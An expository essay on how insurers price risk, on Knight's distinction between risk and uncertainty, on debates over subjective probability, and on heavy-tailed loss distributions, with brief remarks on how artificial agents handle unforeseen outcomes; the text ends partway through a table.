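# Insurable risk, unmeasurable uncertainty, and whether intelligent systems can rely on probability distributions

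## How insurers turn chance into a price, and what the method requires

Insurance is a contract in which an insurer takes a fixed payment and promises to compensate a policyholder if a specified loss occurs. It depends on probability. A large insurer can often predict how many houses will burn next year, though not which ones, and that is enough to set a price. The method runs into difficulty when nobody can predict how many losses will occur, or when a loss occurs that nobody had thought of. Economists have argued about such cases for a century. The argument now also concerns artificial systems that act on their own, since many of them represent what they do not know as probabilities, and some must work in an open environment, where kinds of events can occur that the designers did not list or sample. Insurers are a useful test case because they stake money on their probabilities and eventually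 learn whether those probabilities were accurate.

Many older British insurers carry the name "assurance company". According to Encyclopedia Britannica's *Insurance* (1911), insurers by then used "assurance" for business on lives and "insurance" for fire, marine and other risks, although "assurance" had covered all of them until the end of the sixteenth century. Merchants were pricing insurance on voyages well before anyone had a theory of probability. Gerard de Malynes wrote in 1622 that wind and season affected "the price of assurance", as quoted in the Oxford English Dictionary's *assurance, n*.

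### Averages and spread

A probability distribution is a list of possible outcomes and the probability of each, with the probabilities adding up to one. For a quantity that can take any value in a range, such as a person's height, a curve replaces the list. The mean, or expected value, is the average outcome weighted by probability. The variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean, using the same weights. Its square root, the standard deviation, expresses the spread in the original units.

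Suppose each policy carries a 1% chance of a £50,000 loss in a year and a 99% chance of no loss. The expected loss is 0.01 × £50,000 = £500. The variance is 0.01 × 49,500² + 0.99 × 500² = 24,750,000, so the standard deviation is about £4,975, ten times the mean. *Health Insurance*, a UC Davis economics handout, has the same figures in dollars for the cost of treating a heart attack. The mean is nearly useless as a forecast for one household, which will lose either nothing or £50,000.

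Insurers pool, or combine, many separate exposures to make the average loss more predictable. Two losses are independent when learning about one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. By the law of large numbers, the average of independent draws from one distribution gets closer to the distribution's mean as the number of draws grows, if that mean is finite. How fast this happens depends on the variance. The variances of independent losses add, so the total loss on n policies whose losses each have standard deviation σ has standard deviation σ × √n. Dividing by n gives σ/√n for the average loss per policy.

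| Policies in the pool | Standard deviation of the average loss | As a share of the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4,975 | 995% |
| 100 | £498 | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | £50 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | £5 | 1% |
| Any number, all losses coinciding | £4,975 | 995% |

The average claim cost per policy in a large pool also closely follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. With 10,000 policies, that average falls within about £100 of £500 in 95 years out of 100. A pool of 100 policies is still a gamble, because the insurer expects an average of one claim a year but will have none in about 37 years out of 100 and two or more in about 26.

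All of this depends on the losses being independent. Suppose the 10,000 losses share one cause, such as a weak dam above the town. In 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the other it pays £500 million. The standard deviation of the average stays at £4,975 however many policies it sells. Even a weak correlation between losses limits how much selling more policies can reduce this figure. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from 0 for no linear association to 1 for lockstep. If any two policies' losses have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average cannot fall below σ × √ρ. With a correlation of only 0.01 that floor is about £498, so the average loss on a million such policies is no steadier than on a hundred independent ones.

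### Premium, loading and reserves

The premium, or price of cover, is based on the expected loss, which actuaries call the net premium. An insurer that charged only the expected loss of £500 on each of 10,000 policies would collect £5 million, pay out more than that in nearly half of all years, and on average have nothing left for wages. Insurers therefore add a loading on top of the expected loss to cover expenses, profit and a margin against bad years. *Risk and Insurance*, a study note for trainee actuaries (Anderson and Brown, 2005), gives the example of a pool of 100 car owners, each with an expected repair bill of 750 and a standard deviation of 2,442. A 30% loading brings the premium to 975.

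Expenses can make up much of the price. *Some Aspects of the Economics of Catastrophe Risk Insurance* (Gollier, 2005) puts transaction costs at up to 30% of the premium in lines such as motor insurance, compared with 2 or 3% in financial markets, because insurers must inspect individual risks and check individual claims. Customers still buy insurance because most people dislike large swings in wealth. In the UC Davis handout, a person gets 170 units of satisfaction from a certain income of 100, but only 150 units from an even chance of 50 or 150. Such a person will accept a somewhat lower average income to avoid the gamble.

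Reserves are the money an insurer holds to pay claims that the year's premiums do not cover (accountants would class part of it as capital). Ignoring expenses, if the insurer with 10,000 independent policies charges a loading of £100 per policy, its income covers 120 claims, and claims will exceed that number in about 2% of years. With a further £1 million in reserve, it can pay 140 claims, a number that will be exceeded less than once in 10,000 years. With a million policies, a loading of £10 gives the same protection as £100 does with 10,000. But if every policy produces a claim in the same year, the insurer with 10,000 policies needs about £494 million in reserves on top of its £6 million in premiums.

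The London fire office that opened in 1680 based its calculations on the 750 houses burned in the fourteen years since the Great Fire, at an average loss of £200. According to the Encyclopedia Britannica, its promoters subscribed a guarantee fund of £40,000 and planned to add £20,000 for every 10,000 houses insured. *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints* (2025) gives a modern solvency requirement. The pool must be large enough that the probability that claims equal or exceed premiums within the year stays below a small number ε, which the insurer chooses.

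An insurer can also change what it promises to pay. A deductible leaves the first part of each loss with the policyholder, a policy limit caps the payment, and an exclusion removes a class of loss from cover. In Anderson and Brown's pool of insured cars, a deductible of 500 and a limit of 12,500 per claim cut expected payments from 75,000 to 61,000 and the standard deviation from 24,418 to 20,911. The limit also ensures that each payment has a finite mean and variance, whatever the distribution of the underlying loss.

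### Knight's three kinds of probability

The American economist Frank Knight gave the classic account of what insurers can price this way. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he sorted probability judgements by how people arrive at them.

A priori probability comes from calculation. Anyone who knows that a die is perfect knows that a six has one chance in six, and would learn nothing by throwing it a few hundred thousand times. The throws differ only in factors that are truly indeterminate. Knight thought such cases almost never arise in business. Statistical probability comes from counting. Nobody can deduce the proportion of buildings in a region that will burn, but an insurer can estimate it by tabulating past fires. The estimate describes a group of buildings that are only roughly alike, and Knight doubted that anyone would confidently assign a "real" chance of burning to one building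 on one day.

Knight's third class is estimates, for which there is no valid basis for sorting cases into groups. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer collects the available figures, forms an opinion about the outcome, and probably also judges how far to trust that opinion. That degree of trust can be expressed as a fraction, like any probability, but it isn't based on a count of similar decisions. Knight conceded that one could count successful factory extensions in general, but he found it hard to imagine anybody acting on the result.

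Knight borrowed an example from the economist von Mangoldt to show what happens when the proportions are known. A practically constant share of champagne bottles bursts in the cellar, so the producer treats the breakage as a cost, like labour, and includes it in the price. It hardly matters whether the share is large or small. A producer with too few bottles for a steady share can join with others. This is Knight's principle of insurance, by which grouping converts a contingency into a fixed cost. He overstated it a little when he said that grouping turns any objectively measurable uncertainty into complete certainty. As the pooling example shows, the spread of the average shrinks without reaching zero, and correlation can stop it from shrinking much. Knight knew about correlation and noted that losses come in clusters because fires spread.

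In his next chapter Knight defined two terms that economists still use. "Risk" is uncertainty that people can measure, by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" proper, which later writers call Knightian uncertainty, is the kind that nobody can measure. His own survey of insurance shows that the boundary is less sharp than these definitions suggest. Life insurance came closest to the calculable odds of a die, because age, occupation and a medical examination pick out people with nearly equal chances of death. Fire insurers had defined thousands of classes and still relied heavily on judgement. Sickness and accident risks were harder to measure, because insurers had no objective way to describe and classify the cases. At the other extreme, underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, would insure a coronation against postponement, or the weather in a place without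 weather records, which Knight called almost pure guesswork.

Knight wrote that if the estimates were conservative and competent, premiums still covered losses even on the most unusual contingencies, because one venture's loss offset another's gain. He explained that a good judge's errors tend to cancel over many unrelated judgements, so the exercise of judgement itself forms a loose class of cases. On his account, then, an event can be unique and still insurable. Insurers avoid ordinary business decisions partly because the regularity appears mainly after the fact, and partly because the decisive factors lie inside the person deciding, where no insurer can observe them.

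Knight also conceded that whether the uncertainty can be measured makes no difference to how a person acts in a single isolated case. The person forms a degree of confidence and acts on it either way. Measurability becomes useful when someone can pool many cases.

### What makes a loss insurable

Lists of the conditions for insurability differ in length but largely overlap. Baruch Berliner drew up eight criteria in 1982, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses them to six. *Insurable Risk*, a short statement from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, has five, including that the loss be definite and serious enough to matter. Four conditions are the most important, and each corresponds to a step in the arithmetic above.

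An insurer needs many policies for the average loss to be predictable, and the risks must be similar or a single price will be wrong for most customers. Suppose half the policyholders have a 0.5% chance of a £50,000 loss and half have a 1.5% chance, but the insurer can't tell them apart and charges everyone £500. The safer half, whose expected loss is £250, have reason to leave. If they do, the remaining customers cost the insurer an average of £750 each. Economists call this adverse selection. Knight made the related point that an insurer must be able to argue plausibly that each customer pays a fair share.

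The losses must also be reasonably independent. Anderson and Brown give the example of an insurer that would not cover every shop in one district against fire. Leung and colleagues point to a newer common cause of losses. When many firms build on the same AI model, one failure in it can produce claims from all of them.

The requirement for a finite and estimable mean causes the most trouble. Estimates of the mean become more precise with more records, following the same square-root rule. Ten thousand policy-years of experience give an estimate of the £500 expected loss with a standard deviation of about £50. A hundred policy-years will contain no loss more than a third of the time, and an insurer relying on them would then estimate the expected loss at zero. Pooling does not correct an error in the estimated mean. If the true chance of loss is 2% where the insurer assumed 1%, every policy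 is underpriced by £500, and selling a million of them makes a loss of about £500 million nearly certain. Future losses must also resemble past ones. For electricity networks, *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (2026) lists growing dependence on the weather and changing exposure to extreme events among the reasons why past losses may mislead.

Finally, the insured should have little influence over the loss. People with cover may take less care or exaggerate a claim, which is known as moral hazard. If they do, loss figures from before they had cover no longer apply. According to Gollier, moral hazard is most severe where policyholders largely control their own risk and the insurer cannot see what they do to prevent losses.

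Not every source treats these conditions as strict requirements. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal study of insurance for advanced AI, treats insurability as a matter of degree, with a risk becoming more insurable as it meets more criteria. Gollier argues that the actuarial view is too narrow. Lloyd's underwriters insured against the capture of the Loch Ness monster, and other insurers covered the Ariane V rocket when there was no launch data, yet nobody sells cover against divorce or a missed promotion, for which data are plentiful. He defines a risk as uninsurable only when no price would leave both buyer and seller better off. The Society of Actuaries' *What is (re)Insurable?* also calls it an oversimplification to say that the probability of the insured event must be quantifiable. These objections are sound, but they show only that a sale can take place without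 a reliable estimate of the mean loss. The agreed price may still be badly wrong.

### Four situations that share one name

Everyday speech uses "uncertainty" for all of these cases, and Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty does not fully separate them. Barth and Schreft (2025) point out in *Black Swans and Financial Stability* that Knight never said whether people facing uncertainty at least know which events are possible. They therefore distinguish known events with known or estimable probabilities, known events with unknown probabilities, and events that nobody had conceived of. Insurers need one more distinction, because a known distribution may lack the mean or variance that pooling requires.

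The insurer's method works as described when the distribution is known and has a finite mean and variance. For example, the mean roll of a fair die is 3.5, and the average of a thousand rolls will almost always lie within 0.2 of it.

A distribution can be known exactly and still lack a variance, or even a mean. If someone stands a metre from a very long straight wall and spins a torch so that it stops at a random angle facing the wall, geometry gives the probability that the beam lands on any given stretch of wall. About one spin in 16 lands more than 10 metres to the side, and about one in 157 more than 100 metres. This distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more likely than under a normal distribution. The tail is so heavy that the distribution has no mean or variance, and the average landing position does not settle however many times the person spins the torch.

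Ambiguity means knowing the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. For example, a washing machine of an entirely new design will either last five years or break down sooner, but nobody has owned one for five years, so there is no record of how often each happens. Knight's example is an urn that holds red and black balls in unknown numbers. He thought a man forced to bet on the colour of the next ball would have to treat the chances as equal, though someone who had counted the balls might know they were three to one.

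An unforeseen outcome is missing from the list. A couple planning an outdoor wedding allow for rain, a late caterer and a sick guest, but an hour before the ceremony a swarm of bees settles in the marquee. A beekeeper might have thought of it, but the couple had not, so they had assigned it no probability. Barth and Schreft use "black swan" more narrowly, for a shock with very large effects that lay outside the prevailing understanding of what was possible. They argue that no market can price such an event because nobody knows that there is anything to price. An insurer may still have to pay for one, because some policies cover every cause of loss except those they name, including causes that played no part in setting the premium.

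## The argument over whether every uncertainty can be given a probability

Knight allowed that a manufacturer could express confidence in a plan as a fraction, but he did not regard the fraction as a measurement. Within about ten years of his book, two mathematicians had found a way to measure such confidence from the bets a person is willing to make. Their method covers any event the person can describe, including one that can happen only once. Frank Ramsey worked it out in Cambridge in "Truth and Probability", an essay he wrote in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti independently in Italy soon afterwards.

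### Betting odds as a measure of belief

In *La prévision* (1937), de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event by how they would price a bet on it. For a ticket that pays £100 if a certain ship sinks this year and nothing otherwise, the person's probability of the sinking is the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket, divided by £100. A price of £30 means a probability of 0.3.

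De Finetti worked for the insurer Assicurazioni Generali for more than 30 years. *De Finetti on the Insurance of Risks and Uncertainties*, by Feduzi, Runde and Zappia, describes how he applied the idea to insurance. In his view, an insurer prices each policy as an isolated event, and a portfolio is only a collection of such bets, so the insurer doesn't need Knight's groups of similar cases. De Finetti even thought gains and losses balance better across dissimilar risks, because similar ones are more likely to be correlated.

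So far a person could still name absurd prices, which the Dutch book argument is meant to rule out. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a merchant values three tickets on one voyage, each paying £100, at £10 for the ship's loss in a storm, £20 for its loss to pirates, and £25 for its loss to either. The ship cannot be lost both ways, so the third price ought to be £30. A bookmaker sells the merchant the first two tickets for £30 and buys the third from him for £25. Any payouts cancel, so the merchant loses £5 whatever happens to the ship.

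| What happens | Merchant collects on the first two tickets | Merchant pays out on the third | Merchant's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in a storm | £100 | £100 | −£5 |
| Lost to pirates | £100 | £100 | −£5 |
| Arrives safely | £0 | £0 | −£5 |

The axioms of probability require that every probability lie between 0 and 1, that a certainty have probability 1, and that the probabilities of incompatible events add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem that if a person's prices break any of these rules, some set of bets at those prices guarantees that person a loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman separately proved the converse in 1955, that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss to someone whose prices obey the axioms. De Finetti called such prices coherent.

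The theorem holds, but it does not prove that everyone ought to have coherent prices. The merchant can refuse to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he would make a sure gain if the bookmaker took the opposite side of each bet, and that to exploit some inconsistencies a bookmaker would have to know a very complicated logical truth. According to Feduzi and colleagues, de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage conceded in a 1962 paper that people may have a "non-betting zone", a range of prices at which they will neither buy nor sell. A merchant who would buy the storm ticket at £5 but sell it only at £15 has not revealed one precise probability for the storm. The argument shows how a person's prices must fit together if they have one for every event, but not whether anyone does.

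### Savage's theorem and Friedman's conclusion

Savage had already found a way to start from choices between acts instead of money bets and arrive at probability, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A state is a description of the world that settles whatever the person is unsure about, a consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The two states are that the sixth egg is good and that it is rotten. Breaking it into the bowl produces a six-egg omelette if it is good and ruins the other five eggs if it is rotten.

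Savage proposed seven axioms for reasonable preferences between acts. The first of the four main ones is that a person can rank any two acts, and that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The second, which Savage called the sure-thing principle, is that a choice between two acts does not depend on states in which they have the same consequences. For example, someone choosing between two fire policies that pay the same after a kitchen fire should compare only what they pay after other fires. The third is that which of two events a person would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. The fourth is that, for any preference between two acts, a person can divide the states into events so improbable that changing what happens in any one of them would not reverse the preference. The remaining axioms require that a person's tastes stay the same from state to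 state, that the person prefer at least one consequence to another, and that preferences between acts with infinitely many consequences meet a technical condition.

A person's probabilities can then be inferred from their choices between bets. Suppose someone who regards a coin as fair would rather win £100 if war breaks out than if the coin lands heads seven times running, but would rather bet on six heads than on war. Their probability of war is between 1 in 128 and 1 in 64. The axiom about improbable events guarantees that there are always finer comparisons, which narrow the range to a single number.

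Savage proved that for anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms, there is exactly one assignment of probabilities to events, and a utility scale for consequences, such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Utility is a numerical measure of how much the person likes a consequence, and only its zero and unit are arbitrary. The person need not have any numbers in mind, and two people with the same evidence may have different ones. The probabilities are unique only if tastes stay constant across states, an objection the mathematician Robert Aumann raised in a letter to Savage in 1971. That condition often fails in insurance. Someone who will pay little for cover against serious illness may think the illness unlikely, or may expect to have little use for money when ill, and an observer can't determine which from the person's choices alone.

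Savage's model became the standard one in economics, and according to *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, a history of these debates, economists long regarded Knight's distinction as redundant. In his textbook *Price Theory* (1976), Milton Friedman wrote that he did not believe the distinction was valid, and that economists may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event" (quoted in Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025, *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*).

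That is a bigger claim than Savage's theorem supports. The theorem covers only people whose preferences satisfy its axioms. Daniel Ellsberg had already described in 1961 common and deliberate choices that break the sure-thing principle. Friedman's wording also leaves out events that nobody has conceived of.

### What Knight meant

Knight did not deny that people can put numbers on unique events, so Friedman's objection does not count against him. Knight offered "objective" and "subjective" probability as alternative names for risk and uncertainty. He also described a person's felt uncertainty as the product of two fractions, one for the chance of success and one for the person's trust in that estimate. The psychologist Rakow (2010), in *Risk, uncertainty and prophet*, also reads Knight as treating uncertain business decisions as choices between gambles with subjective probabilities.

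LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, argued that Knight shared the modern view of subjective probability and used "uncertainty" for cases in which moral hazard or adverse selection makes an insurance market break down. Knight's explanation of why nobody insures ordinary business decisions supports this reading because it depends partly on factors inside the decision maker that an insurer cannot observe. Barzel (1987), in *Knight's 'Moral Hazard' Theory of Organization*, found a theory of the firm based on moral hazard in Knight's book. But Knight did not treat "uncertain" and "uninsurable" as the same thing. *The Geneva Risk and Insurance Review 2010* quotes him as writing that "practical difficulties may prevent insurance even where the risk is determinate". He also knew that Lloyd's would insure a coronation based on little more than a guess.

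Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, reject both the traditional reading and the insurance reading. They point out that in the standard model of adverse selection, only the seller knows which used cars are defective, but everyone agrees on what a defective car is. Knight was concerned with cases where people cannot even list the possible outcomes. They cite his remark that in such cases there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". They also cite his insistence, against the economist Irving Fisher, that forming an estimate and judging its worth are separate acts. On their account, the estimate supplies the possible outcomes and the judgement of its worth supplies the probabilities. Two parties need a shared category, such as a house burning down, before they can write a contract about it.

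Knight's text only partly supports this reading. He wrote that a distribution is unknown because the situation is too nearly unique to form a group of similar cases that could be counted, which can be true even when every possible outcome is known. He did mention events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement, but only as a sixth item added for completeness.

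The dispute arose partly because Knight wrote unclearly. Runde (1998), in *Clarifying Frank Knight's Discussion of the Meaning of Risk and Uncertainty*, finds "an elementary confusion" in his formulation. LeRoy and Singell, quoted in Bhide's *Uncertainty and Enterprise*, sympathised with readers who conclude that Knight "had no very clear idea of what he was talking about". Still, his passages on subjective probability are clear enough to show that Friedman was answering a claim Knight had not made. Knight accepted that a person can always produce a number. He wanted to know whether the number rests on a group of cases that others can check and an insurer can pool.

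De Finetti came close to accepting a version of Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. According to Feduzi and colleagues, he wrote in 1967 that what Knight called risks are cases in which different people's valuations differ only slightly, which makes them insurable. But he thought the distinction was a matter of degree and declined to use Knight's terms.

### Small worlds

Savage did not think anyone could apply his theory to everything at once. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". His theory follows the first, because it has a person choose in advance among plans that cover every possible state of the world. At the extreme, a person would choose one policy for the rest of their life after considering everything that could happen. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous", and he thought that even planning a picnic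 or playing a game of chess this way was beyond human powers.

He therefore confined the theory to what he called small worlds, simplified decision problems in which the person lists the states and consequences beforehand in whatever detail seems useful. The cook's problem is a small world with two states, and it leaves out possibilities such as a gas cut or a guest who is allergic to eggs.

Because of those omissions, a "six-egg omelette" is really a gamble in a more detailed world, not a final consequence, since the guest may or may not fall ill. Savage found that a small world can satisfy all his axioms and still produce probabilities that disagree with those of the larger world. He thought the danger of being misled was remote, but admitted he had no practical test for it.

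The British economist Ken Binmore defends the restriction to small worlds in *Rational Decisions* (2009) by asking why anyone should want consistent choices. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais asked Savage to choose between some lotteries, and Savage's answers broke the sure-thing principle. On reflection, Savage decided he had made a mistake and changed one of them. Binmore generalises from this example. A person begins with gut feelings, imagines each piece of evidence that might turn up, asks what it would be reasonable to believe afterwards, and adjusts the judgements until they are consistent. The resulting prior summarises all that reflection, so later updating is routine calculation.

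A person can review every possible surprise in advance only in a small world. In a large world, the prior does not contain a considered response to the surprise that occurs. Someone who meets such a surprise may have good reason to discard the model and start again, even though this is inconsistent with their earlier plans. Binmore therefore accepts Savage's theory for small worlds but rejects extending it to all decisions.

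Someone who thinks every uncertainty can be given a probability can reply that every scientific model leaves things out, and that people replace models when they fail. That is true, but the axioms contain no rule for replacing a model, and they apply again only once somebody has drawn up a new list of states.

### What an underwriter's price reveals

Supporters of the subjective view often cite Lloyd's to argue that if an underwriter will quote a premium on anything, then everything has a probability. John Maynard Keynes had already answered this argument in chapter III of *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He saw probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and he thought people could measure it only when they could count frequencies or divide the possibilities into equally likely cases. In other cases, he thought, they might be able to place a probability between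 limits, and some pairs of probabilities could not even be ranked.

Keynes argued that an underwriter who accepts a premium of 10% of the sum insured shows only that he believes the premium exceeds the risk. The probability could be 2% or 8%, or have no exact value. As quoted by Feduzi and colleagues, Keynes wrote that the practice shows "that many probabilities are greater or less than some numerical measure". Brokers usually quoted different premiums on the same evidence. If many merchants wanted cover against a new tax, the rate rose even though the tax was no more likely, because the underwriter's bets were now unbalanced.

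Keynes's best example was the *Waratah*, a steamer that vanished off South Africa in 1909. Reinsurance rates rose as the days passed, fell when search ships left port, rose when wreckage turned up, and fell again when someone remembered that a disabled ship had once drifted safely for two months. Keynes asked whether anyone could seriously claim that the rates of 75%, 83% and 78% were rationally determined.

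A subjectivist can reply that a quoted premium includes a loading, and that the underwriter's probability is given by the lower price at which the policy would be barely worth selling. This reply is fair but limited. Keynes's argument shows that premiums do not prove that exact probabilities exist, but it does not prove that underwriters lack them.

De Finetti made a concession to Keynes here too. In a 1938 review he considered a slightly oblong die whose four long faces are equally probable and each more probable than either square end. Each long face must then have a probability between 1/6 and 1/4, but symmetry does not determine the exact value. De Finetti expected each person to settle on a number, though he wrote that it "would not be at all irrational" to agree with Keynes that the probability cannot be compared with every number in that range.

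Keynes returned to the subject in a 1937 article defending his *General Theory*. Roulette was not uncertain in his sense, and life expectancy was only slightly uncertain. His examples of real uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, and the price of copper or the rate of interest twenty years ahead. On such matters, he wrote, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". But people still have to act, and he thought they behave as if they had calculated the probabilities. They assume that the present will continue, trust that current prices reflect a sound view of the future, and copy one another. So Keynes and Friedman agreed that people often act as if they had probabilities. Keynes added that judgements with so little evidence behind them are liable to change suddenly and violently, which makes them a poor basis for a twenty-year contract.

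### Consistent odds and accurate odds

An insurer that puts the chance of a £50,000 loss at 1% when it is really 2% underprices every policy, but its prices may still be coherent, meaning consistent with one another. If they are, no bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against it, a set of bets that would lose the insurer money whatever happened. Checking whether the prices are accurate requires comparing them with events, as forecasting scores do.

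The usual reply is that evidence will correct the error. Under Bayes's rule, a person multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the true hypothesis starts with a probability above zero, enough evidence will, under fairly general conditions, move nearly all the probability to it. The method can also represent doubt about a rate. Suppose half of an insurer's experts put the chance of loss at 1% and half at 3%. The average is 2%, which gives an expected loss of £1,000 per policy, but the average loss in a large pool will end up near £500 or £1,500. Feduzi and colleagues make the general point that an error in the estimated rate affects every policy at once, and so acts like a correlation between losses. An insurer that keeps both hypotheses can include this risk in its premiums.

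The reply fails when the model is misspecified, meaning that none of the hypotheses is true. In the earlier example, 10,000 houses stand below a weak dam that has a 1% chance each year of bursting and destroying them all. The insurer doesn't know about the dam. It gives equal prior probability to three hypotheses, under which each house's yearly chance of loss is 1%, 0.1% or 0.001%. All three treat losses as independent. Twenty years then pass without a flood, which has a probability of about 82%.

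The insurer has now seen 200,000 house-years without a loss. The probability of such a record would be less than one in 10⁸⁶ if the chance of a loss were 0.1%, and about 14% if it were 0.001%. After applying Bayes's rule, the insurer is therefore almost certain that the lowest figure is right, and its estimate of the expected loss per house falls to 50p, when the true figure is £500. The calculation is correct, but the insurer has in effect observed one dam for twenty years and counted that as 200,000 separate observations.

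In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved that when a model is misspecified, probability concentrates, as independent observations accumulate, on whichever hypotheses come closest on average to predicting the data. The closest hypothesis may be a bad one, and applying the rule does not reveal this, because it compares the hypotheses only with each other. Adding a hypothesis about dams would have solved the insurer's problem, so the fault lies in the list of hypotheses, not in the use of probability.

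### Outcomes missing from the list

Sometimes nobody can add the missing item. Lehman and colleagues quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who observe that before the wheel existed nobody could discuss the probability of its invention: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." Alasdair MacIntyre had told a similar story in *After Virtue* (1981), crediting the underlying argument to the philosopher Karl Popper. Lehman and colleagues add the case of a caveman asked to estimate the year someone will invent the graphics processor. They side with Knight, as does the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

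The wheel example is slightly weaker than it seems, because people can often describe an unforeseen outcome by its effects. A prehistoric trader could have bet on whether anyone would find an easier way to move heavy loads within ten years, without any idea what the method would be. More generally, people can list the outcomes they know of, add "something else", and give it the remaining probability.

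When new kinds of events keep turning up, the probability that the next one will also be of a new kind can be estimated from data. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing. The probability is roughly the share of past observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. If 20 of an insurer's last 1,000 claims had causes that appear only once in its records, then about 2% of future claims should come from causes it has never seen. The estimate assumes that the process producing the claims doesn't change. It also doesn't predict how large the new claims will be, though a policy limit caps the payment on each.

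Bayes's rule requires a probability for the evidence under each hypothesis, and "something else" is too vague to provide one. Suppose a doctor gives two known diseases a probability of 45% each and something else 10%. A test then produces a strange result that would occur in 1% of patients with one disease and 2% of patients with the other. If the doctor assumes the result would occur in 0.1% of patients with some other condition, the probability of something else drops below 1%. If the doctor assumes 50%, it rises to 79%. The diagnosis depends on this assumption, but the description "something else" gives the doctor no basis for choosing either figure.

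The same gap appears when a person has to act. Lehman and colleagues imagine an artificial agent that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones and then meets an unfamiliar kind. A neural network will return a probability for any input, but they see no theoretical reason to trust the number so far from the training examples, and they think the sensible choice is not to eat the mushroom. A defender of probability can easily explain that choice, but only because the agent has a safe option. The mushroom might be deadly and missing a meal does little harm, so even a vague "something else" is enough to justify caution. If the agent will starve unless it eats one of two unfamiliar mushrooms, "something else" applies equally to both and cannot help it choose.

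### Solomonoff's prior

The most ambitious reply is to put every hypothesis on the list. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to do this in "A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference" (1964). He wrote all observations as a string of zeros and ones, and took as hypotheses all the programs that a general-purpose computer could run to produce such strings. A program n bits long receives the weight 2⁻ⁿ, which is the chance of typing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The prior probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

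M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over every program p whose output begins with x.

To predict the next bit, the method keeps the programs that have reproduced the data so far and compares the total weight of those that output a 1 next with the total for those that output a 0. Shorter programs get more weight, so the method favours simple explanations without excluding complicated ones.

Solomonoff later proved that the method's total error is limited if some computable rule generates the data, possibly with an element of chance. If the shortest program for the rule is K bits long, the squared differences between the method's probabilities and the true ones, added up over an unlimited number of predictions, have an expected total of at most about 0.35 × K. For a rule of 1,000 bits the total is below 350, so the errors must eventually become negligible. The method replaces the vague "something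 else" with a list of definite hypotheses that each predict something. If a computable process governs the world, a program that describes it is already on the list, even if nobody has thought of it.

Nobody can carry out the calculation, because it requires knowing which programs will eventually print the observed data, and Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no general procedure can determine this. Approximations bring back the original problem, because any prediction method that a computer can run will fail to learn some sequence that a simple program can generate. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the argument for this in 1963. One can construct such a sequence by running the method at each step and writing down whichever bit it gives the lower probability. The method then never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half, however much of the sequence it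 has processed.

The list of programs also omits every world that contains the agent, because an agent that used Solomonoff's prior would not be computable. The theory places the agent outside the world, exchanging signals with it. Real agents are part of the world they are trying to predict, and often share it with other agents that are trying to predict them. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue that such an agent cannot hold a complete model of its world because it is smaller than that world. In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein constructed a set of hypotheses that does include agents reasoning about the same set, but their construction relies on an oracle that no ordinary program can implement.

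The weights in Solomonoff's method depend on the choice of computer, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. The choice matters less as data accumulate, but there is little data for a single event with no precedent, so two people who both follow the method can still quote very different premiums.

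## Probability distributions that have no mean or variance

Two people can agree on the probability of every possible loss and still be unable to work out a premium, because a premium starts from the expected loss and some distributions have no finite mean. One example is the distribution of the points where a spinning torch's beam hits a straight wall.

### How an expected loss can be infinite

The most common model of heavy-tailed losses is the Pareto distribution, which the economist Vilfredo Pareto introduced to describe incomes. The probability that a loss X is greater than x is

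P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α, for x ≥ θ.

Here θ is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail index. A lower tail index means a heavier tail. With θ = £1,000 and α = 1, half of all losses are below £2,000, but one in ten exceeds £10,000, one in a hundred exceeds £100,000, and one in a thousand exceeds £1 million.

To find the mean, one multiplies each loss by its probability density, αθ^α/x^(α+1), and integrates:

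mean = αθ^α × ∫ x^(−α) dx, from θ to infinity.

The integral is finite only if α is greater than 1, and the mean is then αθ/(α − 1). At α = 1 the integral up to x is ln(x/θ), which grows slowly but without limit. The variance also requires the mean of X², which involves the integral of x^(1−α) and is finite only if α is greater than 2. So a Pareto distribution with α between 1 and 2 has a finite mean but an infinite variance.

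The table shows how much losses of different sizes add to the mean when θ is £1,000.

| Size of loss | α = 2 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 to £10,000 | £1,800 | £2,303 | £2,162 |
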